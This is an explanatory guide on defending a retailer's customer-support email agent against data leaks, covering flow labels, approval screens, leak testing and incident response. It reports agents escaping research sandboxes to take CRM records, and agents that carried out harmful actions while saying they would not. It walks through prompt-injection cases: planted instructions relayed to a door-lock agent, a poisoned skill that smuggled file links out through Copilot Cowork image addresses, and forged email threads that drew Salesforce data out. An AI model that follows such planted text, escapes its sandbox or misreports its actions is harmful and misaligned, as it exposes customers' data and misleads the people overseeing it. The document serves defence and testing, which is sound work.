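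An attacker can exploit the connection. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which agents broadcast messages to each other. They installed a web search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but its message reached a trusted agent that did, and that agent opened the door. They found that an instruction planted in a web page could make a search agent with no hidden instructions send the same request, and in both cases the trusted agent was a confused deputy.

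SEAgent stopped the attack by following the path through both agents to the lock. Ji and colleagues had no large set of tests for this kind of attack, so their evidence is a case study. They also ran 60 tasks with groups of agents to measure speed and task success. They did not apply the security rules in those runs, so the results do not show how much legitimate cooperation the rules would block.

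The split works only if labels pass between agents along with the text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two designs that do this. SafeFlow passes risk labels through a graph that links tasks, messages and tools. Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels, which keeps the data out of the instructions the receiving agent uses to plan.

More simply, the retailer could have the reading agent send no free text, only a ticket number and the name of a reply template, such as "parcel swapped". The sending agent would choose the tone and greeting, and the host would add any customer data after checking the flow rules. The sending agent would never see Ben's record and so could not disclose it. But it would have so little left to do that the retailer might replace it with an ordinary program.

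Splitting tools between agents also protects nothing if the tools accept requests from anyone. Mariano Gomez (2026), in *Scoped for the Agent, Open to the URL*, describes a sales demonstration he built in Copilot Studio. Three specialist agents shared a server with eight tools. The sales agent could use four of them, and the finance and inventory agents two each. Copilot Studio enforced this division regardless of the models' output. But Gomez found that the server itself had no authentication, so a program that contacted it directly would have bypassed the division.

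### Where to put the check

The check requires information about what the agent has read and who will receive the email. The retailer could put the check in the reply tool, in a proxy between the agent and its tools, or in a hook that the agent platform provides.

A check inside the reply tool is hardest to bypass because every email has to pass through the tool. But the mail system has no access to the agent's queries, so the host has to supply the label in a form the model can't alter. The tool can use the ticket number to look up the label in a table that only the host can write to. If the table has no entry for the ticket, the tool should refuse to send the email.

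A proxy receives every tool call and result, so it can maintain the labels itself. ChainCaps is a proxy of about 1,200 lines of code that requires no changes to the model or the tools. When a tool has no manifest, ChainCaps searches the tool's name and description for words that suggest it could send data out, and blocks any such tool that nobody has approved. In the researchers' collection of tools, this search found every tool that could send data out but also flagged many harmless ones. The tools must accept requests only from the proxy, because it can't check calls that bypass it.

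A tool that reads and sends data in a single call can leak it before the context's label is updated. One of the office tasks in *APPA* includes a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checks the label before the call finds nothing confidential in the context and allows the call, and the label changes only after the ledger has been sent. APPA therefore works out in advance what the label would be after the read and checks the recipient against that. The retailer would need the same check for a tool that fetches an invoice and emails it in one call.

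Hooks let a business attach its own program to fixed points in an agent's work. Microsoft previewed them for Copilot Studio at the end of September 2026, for agents that run on the GitHub Copilot harness, which it renamed the Microsoft Copilot harness a month later (Microsoft, 2026). As *The Workflow That Runs Every Time* (Gomez, 2026) explains, a hook can run at six points, including before and after each tool call. It runs every time, whether or not the model would select it as relevant. Only a hook that runs before a tool call can block anything.

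In Gomez's example, the hook refuses any email to an address outside the company. That would suit an internal assistant, but the retailer's customers all have outside addresses. The retailer would need two hooks that share a table. One would run after each query and record whose data the agent had read, under the conversation's ID. The other would run before each email and compare the recipient with that entry.

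These hooks fail open, which is their main weakness. If the program crashes, takes too long or returns an answer that Copilot Studio can't read, the agent carries on as if the hook did not exist. Microsoft's documentation advises against using a hook as the only safeguard for a critical rule. If the hook after the query failed, the hook before the email could still refuse to send because it would find no entry, but nothing would stop the email if the second hook failed. An attacker might therefore disable the check by slowing the program down, perhaps with thousands of tickets at once.

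Other Microsoft products work differently. One agent product has an optional hook setting that blocks a tool's result if the hook's program crashes. Copilot Studio can also consult Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, before each tool call. Microsoft (2026) says that Defender decides whether to allow or block the action. But Defender is a general security product with no access to the retailer's flow-rule table, so the retailer can't expect it to recognise that an ordinary delivery address is going to the wrong customer.

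If the retailer built its agent in Copilot Studio, it could use the hooks to record what the agent reads and to explain refusals to the model, so that the model can offer the customer an alternative. The reply tool would run on the retailer's own server and make the final check. If a hook failed, the server would find no label for the ticket and hold back the email.

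## Deciding which emails a person must approve

The retailer's reply tool can apply a rule marked "allow" or "deny" automatically. Four of the thirteen rows in the flow-rule table are marked "ask" instead. When an email falls under one of those rows, the host holds the draft until a staff member approves or rejects it.

Approval is the last chance to stop an email, because nobody can recall it from an outsider's mailbox. But by the time a reviewer opens the draft, the agent has already read the records and the model provider has received them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that approval also can't stop an action that the policy already allows, because nobody is asked to review it. When someone is asked, approval works only if they notice the problem.

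### Salesforce's default and an objection to it

Claw Times reported that Salesforce made human confirmation the default for its agents' emails after PipeLeak. A business should still check its own setup because, according to Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, a custom action can send email without confirmation unless the operator turns the setting on for that action.

Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, dismissed human approval as a remedy in *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*: "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." Paz has a commercial reason to object, because Capsule sells an alternative in which small language models assess every tool call before it runs. Elia Zaitsev of CrowdStrike, a larger security company, told the same outlet that judging an agent's intent sometimes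 works but "cannot always work". Zaitsev also has a commercial interest, because CrowdStrike sells a product that monitors what programs actually do.

Paz is right about an agent that needs a person's approval at every step. But Salesforce's default requires approval only for emails, and a business can limit it further, to emails that its rules don't clearly allow or block.

### Five hours or fifteen minutes

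Suppose a staff member must approve all 400 of the agent's daily emails. At 45 seconds each, that takes five hours a day. If automatic flow rules handle all but 20 of the emails, approving the rest takes 15 minutes.

The 45 seconds is an assumption, but experiments suggest it is reasonable. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent. With the full evidence on screen, the median decision took between 33 and 39 seconds, depending on the layout. The retailer's reviewer also has to read the email, so a slightly longer time is plausible.

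Five hours a day is 1,825 hours a year, about one full-time job. Customers who write at night would also wait until morning for a delivery date that the agent could have sent at once. With 20 approvals a day, 95 percent of customers get an immediate answer, and Paz's objection is much weaker.

### How often people approve without checking

The largest measurement comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

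At 45 seconds per email, a reviewer with 400 to approve would pass her fiftieth in under 40 minutes. With only 20 a day, she wouldn't reach 50 in a day, although the study didn't test whether fatigue builds up from one day to the next.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were working in a practice environment and had less to lose than the retailer's staff would, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. They were also reviewing programming commands, and a support worker may find it easier to spot a wrong name in an email.

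The testers rejected only six commands that the automated check had let through, so a person who rechecks for the same danger may add very little. The retailer will get more from a reviewer who answers questions the program can't.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may examine plans more closely because plans arrive less often and include more explanation, or they may have more reasons to want a different plan.

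People outside the software industry also approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 such oversteps, or 40.3 percent. Some were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, but 12 of the 34 participants let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require.

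These participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that pace, the retailer's reviewer would finish 400 emails in about 53 minutes, and a manager might mistake that speed for efficiency.

Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that decided on everything. When a rule led to a prompt for one of the seven unwanted actions, participants approved the action two times out of three. The extra recruits who joined late all went into this group, so the comparison is weaker than a fully random one. Still, a manager who fills in the flow-rule table may be similarly tempted to write "ask" wherever a decision is hard, which only leaves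 the decision to a busier person.

Too many prompts can also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt had too little information for the user to judge the action's effect.

### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer can't judge a data flow from a message such as "The agent wants to send an email to the courier. Approve?" Hossain and colleagues measured how much the content of the approval request matters. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look correct, so the reviewer can spot the problem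 only by knowing what the file contains and what the user asked for.

Each of four groups saw a different version of the approval screen, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
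| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last gain, from a log to a clearer layout, could be due to chance, because each version had only 20 participants. Reviewers using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests and rejected 14 percent of the legitimate ones, which for the retailer would mean rejecting about three good emails a day out of 20.

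Suppose the courier has lost a blood pressure monitor that Anna ordered, and the agent drafts a claim. The flow-rule table says "ask" for such claims. The reviewer's screen could show this:

| Item | What the screen shows | Where the host gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The courier's claims address, with no copies | The message waiting to go out |
| Data | Name, tracking number, description and value of the goods | The message and its attachments |
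| Source | Anna's record and no other customer's | The label on the agent's context |
| Purpose | Claim for a lost parcel | The ticket type |
| Reason for asking | The description may reveal a health condition | The flow-rule table |

The screen shows the full text below the table. The reviewer can quickly confirm the recipient and concentrate on whether the courier needs to know what the parcel contained. She might change the description to "small electrical appliance".

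The agent should not supply any of these entries. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to his boss. The agent, which has been compromised, blind-copies an attacker and omits that recipient from its description of the email. The researchers asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the request. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when a separate program built the approval screen from the actual email. Across a wider set of attacks, the models caught 30 percent using the agent's descriptions and 98 percent using the separately built screens. The researchers did not test human reviewers, but a person is no more likely than a model to notice a recipient that the screen leaves out.

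The retailer's reply tool doesn't allow hidden copies, so this trick would fail. A manipulated agent could still write "The customer has agreed to this" beside its draft. The host can leave out the agent's explanations or put them in a separate box marked as unverified.

A clearer screen may not help reviewers catch every kind of violation. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with the clearer layout, the same as with the plain log. A ticket that involves two customers and a courier could have such a chain, so the reviewer may need to open the individual steps.

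### Sending exactly what the reviewer approved

An approval is useless if the message can change afterwards. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) adapts the digital-signature principle that what people see must be what they sign. A trusted program must build the approval screen from the real action and show every fact that matters for security. The agent must not be able to alter the screen or answer for the user, and the approval must not permit any other action.

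Under the third condition, the retailer can't request approval by emailing the support inbox, because the agent reads that inbox and could mistake a forged "yes" for real approval. Staff should approve drafts in a separate application that the agent can't reach.

The host can meet the last condition by storing the draft and sending the stored copy. Alternatively, it can compute a hash of the recipient, subject, text and attachments, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The reply tool then sends the email only if the hash still matches. European payment rules similarly make the code a customer enters valid only for the amount and payee on the screen. If the reviewer edits the blood pressure claim, the host has to check the new version against the flow rules and attach her approval to that version.

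Software for building agents often allows an action to change after a person has approved it. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in four of the eight products where they could test for it. They also recommend that each approval work only once, like the tokens in ChainCaps, and expire after a set time.

The effect of an email can change after approval even if its text doesn't. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and lists alias expansion as one cause. Suppose a supervisor approves an email to escalations@ on Friday, and a contractor joins that list on Saturday. If the email goes out on Monday, it reaches someone she never considered. The host should expand the list before asking for approval, show the individual recipients, and ask again if they change. It should also show the contents of any linked file and ask again if they change, or attach a fixed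 copy instead.

Weng built a prototype that checks the commands programmers run and tested it on 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary tools. It missed 10 percent of them. It also marked 87 percent of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, which would give users far too many prompts. Emails are much easier to show accurately because a reviewer can read the recipient and the text, whereas a short command can start a long program that the reviewer doesn't see.

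### An exemption that leaked files

Businesses reduce the number of approval prompts by exempting actions that seem safe, and an email to the user's own address seems about as safe as an email can be. Microsoft exempted these emails in Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's email, chats and files, and Willison drew attention to the result in May 2026.

Microsoft says in its documentation that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. The security company PromptArmor found that Cowork did not ask before emailing its own user, and that users had no setting to change this.

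In PromptArmor's attack, the researchers hid five malicious lines in an 81-line skill, a file of instructions that teaches the agent a routine. An attacker might do the same with a file that people download from the internet. The user installed the skill and later asked Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork then collected links that let anyone who had them download the user's files without a password. It put the links into the addresses of images in a Teams message to the user, and they reached the attacker when the user opened the message.

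The attack succeeded in all five trials. Cowork's record of its actions never showed the content of the message, so the user had little chance to notice the theft. Scheduled tasks increase the danger because Cowork can repeat the theft every week with nobody watching. Microsoft released Cowork to all Microsoft 365 Copilot customers on June 16, 2026, while support for data loss prevention was still "coming soon", according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*.

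The exemption was based only on who would receive the message and did not account for what would happen when that person opened it. The retailer similarly exempts replies to Anna's registered address. This is safe only because the host sends plain text and removes any links the agent writes. If the retailer later allows images in its emails, it must reconsider the exemption. The approval application needs the same restriction, because a draft that loads images could leak data when the reviewer opens it, before she has approved anything.

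Users can also create exemptions. Cowork's approval dialog offers "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation, and "Approve All", which accepts every waiting request at once. The retailer should offer neither, since its reviewers see only the emails that its rules could not settle.

### When to refuse, send or ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the system first block whatever the rules forbid, then let through whatever they allow, and ask a person about the rest. The paper classifies actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. An email to an outsider can never be undone, so the retailer has to sort its emails by possible harm and by whether a program has enough information to decide.

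| Outcome | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent's job never requires the flow, or a support worker has no authority to permit it | One customer's record to another customer, order history to the courier, marketing |
| Send | A program can check the data, recipient and purpose, and a mistake would do little harm | Delivery day or invoice to the registered address, tracing details to the courier |
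| Ask | The decision depends on a fact or judgment that the reviewer can supply and the program can't | A spouse's question, a claim that describes sensitive goods, health details after an injury |

The system should **refuse** some emails even if a reviewer would have approved them, because tired reviewers approve almost anything. Anthropic applies this principle to data theft. Its automated check never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally. The retailer can likewise let an authorised employee send an unusual email from her own account.

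After a refusal, the agent must not keep trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a programmer who refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit he had tried to set. The retailer's host should pass the ticket to staff after one refusal. This also protects the reviewer from an attacker who tries to wear her down. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, floods of requests got through 45 to 60 percent of the time, even with the researchers' own defence in place.

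If reviewers approve the same kind of email every time, the retailer may want to change its rule from "ask" to "allow". *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Before the retailer changes the rule, someone who is not rushed should check that a sample of the approved emails was harmless.

An email belongs in the "Ask" category only if the reviewer can get the information she needs to decide. She can ask Anna about her husband's question, but if the label is missing, she can't tell from a draft whether the agent used Ben's record. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such uncertain cases to a person, with the missing evidence stated on the screen. That works for an occasional email. If a fault removes the labels from every ticket, the retailer should stop the agent until someone fixes the fault, because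 400 unexplained drafts would recreate the five-hour queue and the reviewer would have nothing to check them against.

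## Testing the agent before release and monitoring it afterwards

A developer can test the query tool by requesting Anna's delivery status, and the reply tool by sending a message to a test address. Both tools can pass even if the agent later puts Ben's street into an email to Anna, because neither test tracks data from a record to a recipient. To test the combination, the retailer has to start each run with an incoming email, let the agent and the host run as usual, and examine everything that leaves the system.

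### Invented customers with marked data

The retailer needs a test copy of its system with the same model, tools, flow rules and checks. The copy uses a CRM filled with invented customers and a mail server that accepts every message but delivers none. Real records would be a poor choice because a leak from the test system would expose actual customers' data.

Each invented customer has details that appear nowhere else, such as a unique phone number, a street that doesn't exist and a made-up word in the staff notes. Testers call these markers canaries. If Ben's made-up word turns up in an email to Anna, a text search can find it and identify the record it came from. *CanaryBench* (2026) applies this method to summaries of groups of conversations. Of 1,835 planted markers, 51 (2.8 percent) appeared in the summaries.

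The search has to cover every exit in the retailer's inventory, including attachments and messages to other agents. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test for groups of agents, uses one log format to record seven channels through which data can escape, so a tester can examine them together.

A search for exact text misses paraphrases, as DLP does, so *AgentLeak* uses a language model alongside pattern matching to judge whether a message discloses private data. The retailer could use such a model to select suspicious emails for a person to read.

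A count of zero leaks means little until the retailer knows that its search works. The retailer can check the search by deliberately sending 20 forbidden emails through the test system, half with copied markers and half with paraphrases. If the search finds only 15, it will probably miss some of the agent's leaks too.

### The tickets to include

| Type of ticket | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
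| Ordinary | Anna asks when her grinder will arrive | Anna receives the delivery day and nothing from any other record |
| Ordinary, with an outside recipient | Anna's parcel is lost | The courier receives the four permitted fields |
| Mistaken | A customer mistypes an order number that belongs to Ben | The agent asks for the right number and discloses nothing about Ben |
| Ambiguous | Two customers are named Anna Weber | The host establishes which one is writing, or passes the ticket to staff |
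| Planted instruction | A complaint about a toaster contains a hidden request for another customer's record | The customer gets an answer about the toaster |

The retailer should plant instructions everywhere strangers can write, including attachments, the wholesale form and any staff notes that quote customers. It should also run tickets in sequence. If Ben's ticket runs just before Anna's and a marker from his record appears in her reply, the host has carried data over between them.

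Some tests should break a control on purpose. A tester can delete the label for a ticket, crash the hook that runs before each email, or merge two customers' records. The reply tool should block the email in the first two cases. It will probably still send the email when records are merged, so the retailer needs another way to find them.

### Two customers with the same name

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tests ambiguity in the database rather than in the customer's request, where most published tests put it. It uses 87 tasks from a retail test in which customers identify themselves by name and zip code, and adds a second customer with the same name and zip code to each task. The original lookup tool returns only the first match, without indicating that there is another.

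Thirteen agents attempted every task. When the other customer came first in the database, the agents changed that customer's account in 23.2 percent of conversations and revealed that customer's data in 92.7 percent. When the other customer came second, the agents did neither in any conversation, so a tester who tried only that order would have missed both failures.

The researchers then compared four versions of the lookup. In these runs, the simulated customer knew her street and would give it if asked. The table shows results averaged over both database orders.

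| What the lookup returns | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details in full | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the house number partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer gives a matching street | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

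Hiding part of the address reduced most harms but created a new one, because agents read out both streets and asked the customer to choose. Asking for the street first prevented all three harms without reducing task completion, since agents completed 66.0 percent of tasks when only one customer matched.

Newer models do not solve this problem. On 40 of the tasks, two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations when the first-match lookup returned the other customer. In separate tests, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted when the search result listed or counted a second matching record, but they acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs when it contained only the first match. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent must act without asking equally often whether the database contains one match or two, if nothing it can read differs between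 the two cases.

At the retailer, the host selects the record, so the host's lookup needs this test. Testers should give it two customers who share a name and a couple who share an email address, try each pair in both orders, and confirm that it stops whenever it finds more than one match. It also has to verify identity separately. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a question about the street lets in anyone who knows the answer, and Anna's former partner may well know it.

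### What to count

The retailer needs four measures:

- **Forbidden flows:** the share of runs in which any data reached a recipient that the flow rules don't allow.
- **Records exposed:** the number of customers whose data went out in each leaking run, with both the average and the maximum.
- **Wrong blocks:** the share of legitimate emails that the system refused to send, or held for approval when the rules said "allow".
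- **Tasks completed:** the share of tickets that ended with a correct answer to the right person.

Suppose one version of the agent leaks one record in each of four runs out of 1,000, while another leaks in only one run but exposes 600 records. The second version leaks a quarter as often but exposes 150 times as many records. Dong and colleagues reported both the share of sessions that leaked and the number of forbidden values in each leak.

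A test report should include both leaks and completed tasks, because an agent can avoid leaks by never answering anyone. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) presents a privacy system and a set of 5,873 tasks, and measures the share of final actions with no detected leak. With some models, the system often protected privacy by completing only part of the task. Zhao and colleagues address this by counting a conversation as clean only if the agent completed the task without harming the other customer. With the lookup that returned every match, agents completed 54.9 percent of tasks but only 41.6 percent cleanly.

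The testers should record what the model tried to send as well as what left the system. If the model proposed 30 forbidden emails and the reply tool blocked them all, no data escaped. But the retailer now knows that its customers' privacy depends on that tool alone, and that a fault in it would immediately put their data at risk.

### AgentDojo and its successors

This way of testing comes largely from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the set of tasks that several of the designs above used to measure their defences. It has 97 user tasks, each set in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank or travel agency. Each task is paired with attackers' goals for the same setting, such as emailing a security code to an outsider, which gave 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the later total at more than 900.

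After each run, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the agent did what the user asked and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an instruction that hijacked the agent could hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection attacks, measured how many tasks an agent completed without an attack, how many it completed correctly under attack, and how many attacks succeeded. No model completed more than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded in less than 25 percent of cases against the best agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of a weak model.

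Since leading models now resist AgentDojo's original attacks unaided, a retailer would learn little by running them on a new model.

Newer tests are harder. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and includes outside text with helpful instructions that the agent should follow. A support agent needs this kind of test because a defence that ignored every instruction in an email would also ignore a customer's request for an invoice.

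*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the retailer's case. The platform simulates more than 50 systems, including Salesforce and Gmail. In one attack, a forged email thread makes it appear the user has already approved a disclosure, and the agent takes confidential data from Salesforce and emails it out.

The researchers tested eight combinations of agent software and model. On CRM tasks, attacks by outsiders succeeded between 32.4 and 69.9 percent of the time against seven of them, and 9.3 percent of the time against the eighth, which was built on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The attacks were unusually strong because the researchers kept only those that had already worked on another agent. All the companies have since released newer models, so the rates are more useful as a warning about this type of attack than as an estimate for an agent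 launched today.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then said they would not do it. A tester who read only the final answer would have wrongly recorded a pass, so the retailer should take its counts from the test mail server.

Public tests don't include the retailer's flow rules, so they can't show whether the agent sends the courier the right four fields. The retailer can reuse attacks from these tests, but it has to write its own test tickets.

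### How many clean runs are enough

An agent that completes 300 test runs without a forbidden flow may still have a leak rate above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The retailer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, an agent that sends 400 emails a day would leak data four times a day.

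For any large number of clean runs n, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 4 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 a month |
| 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 a month |

The agent sends about 12,000 emails a month, so the retailer needs about 36,000 test runs without a leak to show that the agent leaks no more than once a month. If one run leaks, the retailer needs about 57,000 runs in total to show the same thing. If it then fixes the cause, it has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. It also has to start again if it changes the model or the agent's instructions.

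A computer can do 36,000 runs fairly easily, but someone has to write enough different tickets. Running 300 tickets 120 times each would reveal failures that happen at random on those tickets. But if a leak depends on what the customer asks, the retailer has tried only 300 requests, and the upper bound on the leak rate for new requests is still about 1 percent.

An overall leak rate can also hide a higher rate on one type of ticket. If one ticket in 20 concerns a lost parcel, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even 15 runs without a leak are consistent with a leak rate as high as 18 percent on lost-parcel tickets. The retailer should therefore test extra tickets of the riskier types and report their results separately.

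The bounds assume that future emails resemble the test emails, but an attacker can keep changing his approach until something works. Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) that fixed tests often overstate how well defences hold up against such an attacker.

Restrictions outside the model need far fewer test runs. If the host takes the recipient from the customer's record, a programmer can read the code and test each branch. The retailer needs thousands of runs only for what the model still decides, which is mainly the wording of free-text replies. Using templates for more replies reduces the number of emails subject to the uncertain rate.

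### Linking each email to the query before it

After release, the retailer must be able to trace any outgoing email back to every record the agent read before writing it. Separate logs in the CRM and the mail system don't allow this. Microsoft recommends correlation IDs, shared reference numbers that connect the agent's run to each tool call and the system that carried it out. The retailer can use its ticket number as the ID.

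| Event | What the log records, along with the ticket number and time |
|---|---|
| An email arrives | The sender, the matched customer number and the result of the identity check |
| The agent queries the CRM | The agent's identity and version, the view it used, the customer numbers returned and the names of the fields |
| The host checks a draft | The label, the flow rule it applied, the outcome and the name of any reviewer |
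| An email leaves | Every final recipient, the attachments and the mail server's message number |

With these entries, a short program can list every email whose recipient doesn't match the customer whose record the agent read, as well as queries that don't belong to any ticket.

The log should contain customer numbers and field names, but not the values in those fields, or it will become a second customer database. Investigators can find the full text of an email in the retailer's mail archive, which has its own access rules. The agent's explanations are a poor substitute for these entries. Microsoft warns that a log with only the model's responses "looks present but is useless for forensics."

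### Warning signs

**Bulk queries.** The agent normally reads about 400 records a day, and the host stops it at 600. The CRM should keep its own count, because the host's count will look normal if someone steals the agent's credentials and queries the CRM directly. At one record a second, the thief could copy all 50,000 records in less than 14 hours, so a daily report might arrive too late. An alarm set at 50 records in ten minutes would go off in under a minute.

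**New recipients.** The reply tool should email only registered addresses and the courier. Any other recipient means a control has failed or someone has bypassed it. An invoice request soon after a change to the registered address is also worth checking.

A thief who reads 20 extra records a day won't trigger an alarm based on volume. Comparing each query with its ticket would reveal the unrelated records on the first day, unless the thief also falsified the ticket numbers.

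The retailer can also set a trap by adding invented customers to its live CRM. These customers never place orders or write in, so the agent has no reason to read their records. If the CRM holds 100 of them alongside the 50,000 real customers, someone who copies 1,000 records at random has about an 87 percent chance of taking at least one invented record.

Less specific alarms can overwhelm the people who have to answer them. If the agent sends 400 ordinary emails a day, a rule that flags 1 percent of them produces four false alarms a day, or 1,460 a year. If a real theft happens only every few years, staff will have learned to dismiss the alarm long before one occurs. The signs above are useful because they should almost never appear in normal work.

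### Two cases of late detection

WorkOS, which sells login software to other businesses, discovered a breach in October 2026 through unusual CRM activity. An outsider had accessed an internal tool that combined data from the company's CRM and customer support systems. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to October 25. The intruder retrieved records in bulk on October 30, and an employee noticed the high volume of queries only after the retrieval had ended.

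WorkOS's first statement, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported signs of an AI-assisted hacking framework. Four days later, the company identified the source as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. The agent had found a tool on the open internet and logged in with a predictable credential meant for software development. It took contact details, account histories and summaries of customer conversations. The researcher told WorkOS they had deleted the data and had not shared it with anyone.

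The tool did not limit the rate of requests. Monitoring the volume of queries helped WorkOS find the breach, but a limit would have slowed the copying. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that WorkOS has since worked on alerts for unusual access patterns. WorkOS also began testing its own internet-facing systems with the same hacking framework.

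CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, investigated cases in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluation and entered the live systems of Indian organisations. According to a notice of October 15, 2026 in CERT-In's *Advisories*, the agents used exposed credentials to read business records, including personal data. Unlike WorkOS, none of these organisations detected the intrusion. In every case, CERT-In learned of it from the company that provided the AI model.

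These cases show that valid credentials can make an intruder's queries look routine. They aren't evidence of how often such intrusions go unnoticed, because CERT-In heard about them from the AI companies. In both the Indian and WorkOS cases, the agents came from outside and did not need permission to send email. The retailer's own agent would be even harder to catch by query volume, because its account is supposed to query the CRM all day.

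CERT-In advised AI developers to give each run of an agent a separate, short-lived identity and to keep tamper-evident logs, according to *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* (Kanchwala, 2026). The advice was for companies that test agents, but it would also help the retailer. If the agent uses a separate identity for each ticket, the retailer can tell from the CRM's log which ticket a query belonged to, even when the host's log is missing.

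### Stopping the agent and finding out what it sent

If the log shows that the agent emailed Anna's record to an unknown address, the retailer should first turn off the reply tool, because that stops further emails at once. It should then revoke the agent's credentials for the CRM and the mail system, along with any tokens the agent has passed to other services. Staff take over the tickets. Someone must also save the logs and the agent's stored contexts before anyone restarts the system and overwrites them.

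Microsoft advises businesses to practise this by disabling the agent's identity and replacing its credentials. A rehearsal might show that a token still works an hour after the retailer revoked it, or that the only person who can turn off the reply tool is on holiday.

A partial repair can be dangerous. CERT-In found that attackers in a separate criminal campaign returned within days to victims that had fixed only some of their weaknesses, and attacked on a larger scale. CERT-In recommends treating a system as compromised until a forensic examination has cleared it.

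Next, the retailer has to find out whose data was sent, which fields, and to whom. It can begin with the known email and search for other messages to the same recipient, then for other tickets that contain the same planted text. The mail server's record shows what the retailer sent, even if the agent reported something different. If the log is incomplete, it is safest to assume that the agent leaked everything it read on the affected tickets. WorkOS compared the researcher's request details and timestamps with its own logs, and an outside forensics firm checked the result.

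The retailer can ask the recipient to delete the email. An honest customer who received it by mistake will probably do so, which lowers the risk to Anna, but the retailer can't rely on a promise from an unknown attacker.

Before the agent goes back to work, the ticket that caused the leak should join the test set, with several variations.

### Deciding whom to notify

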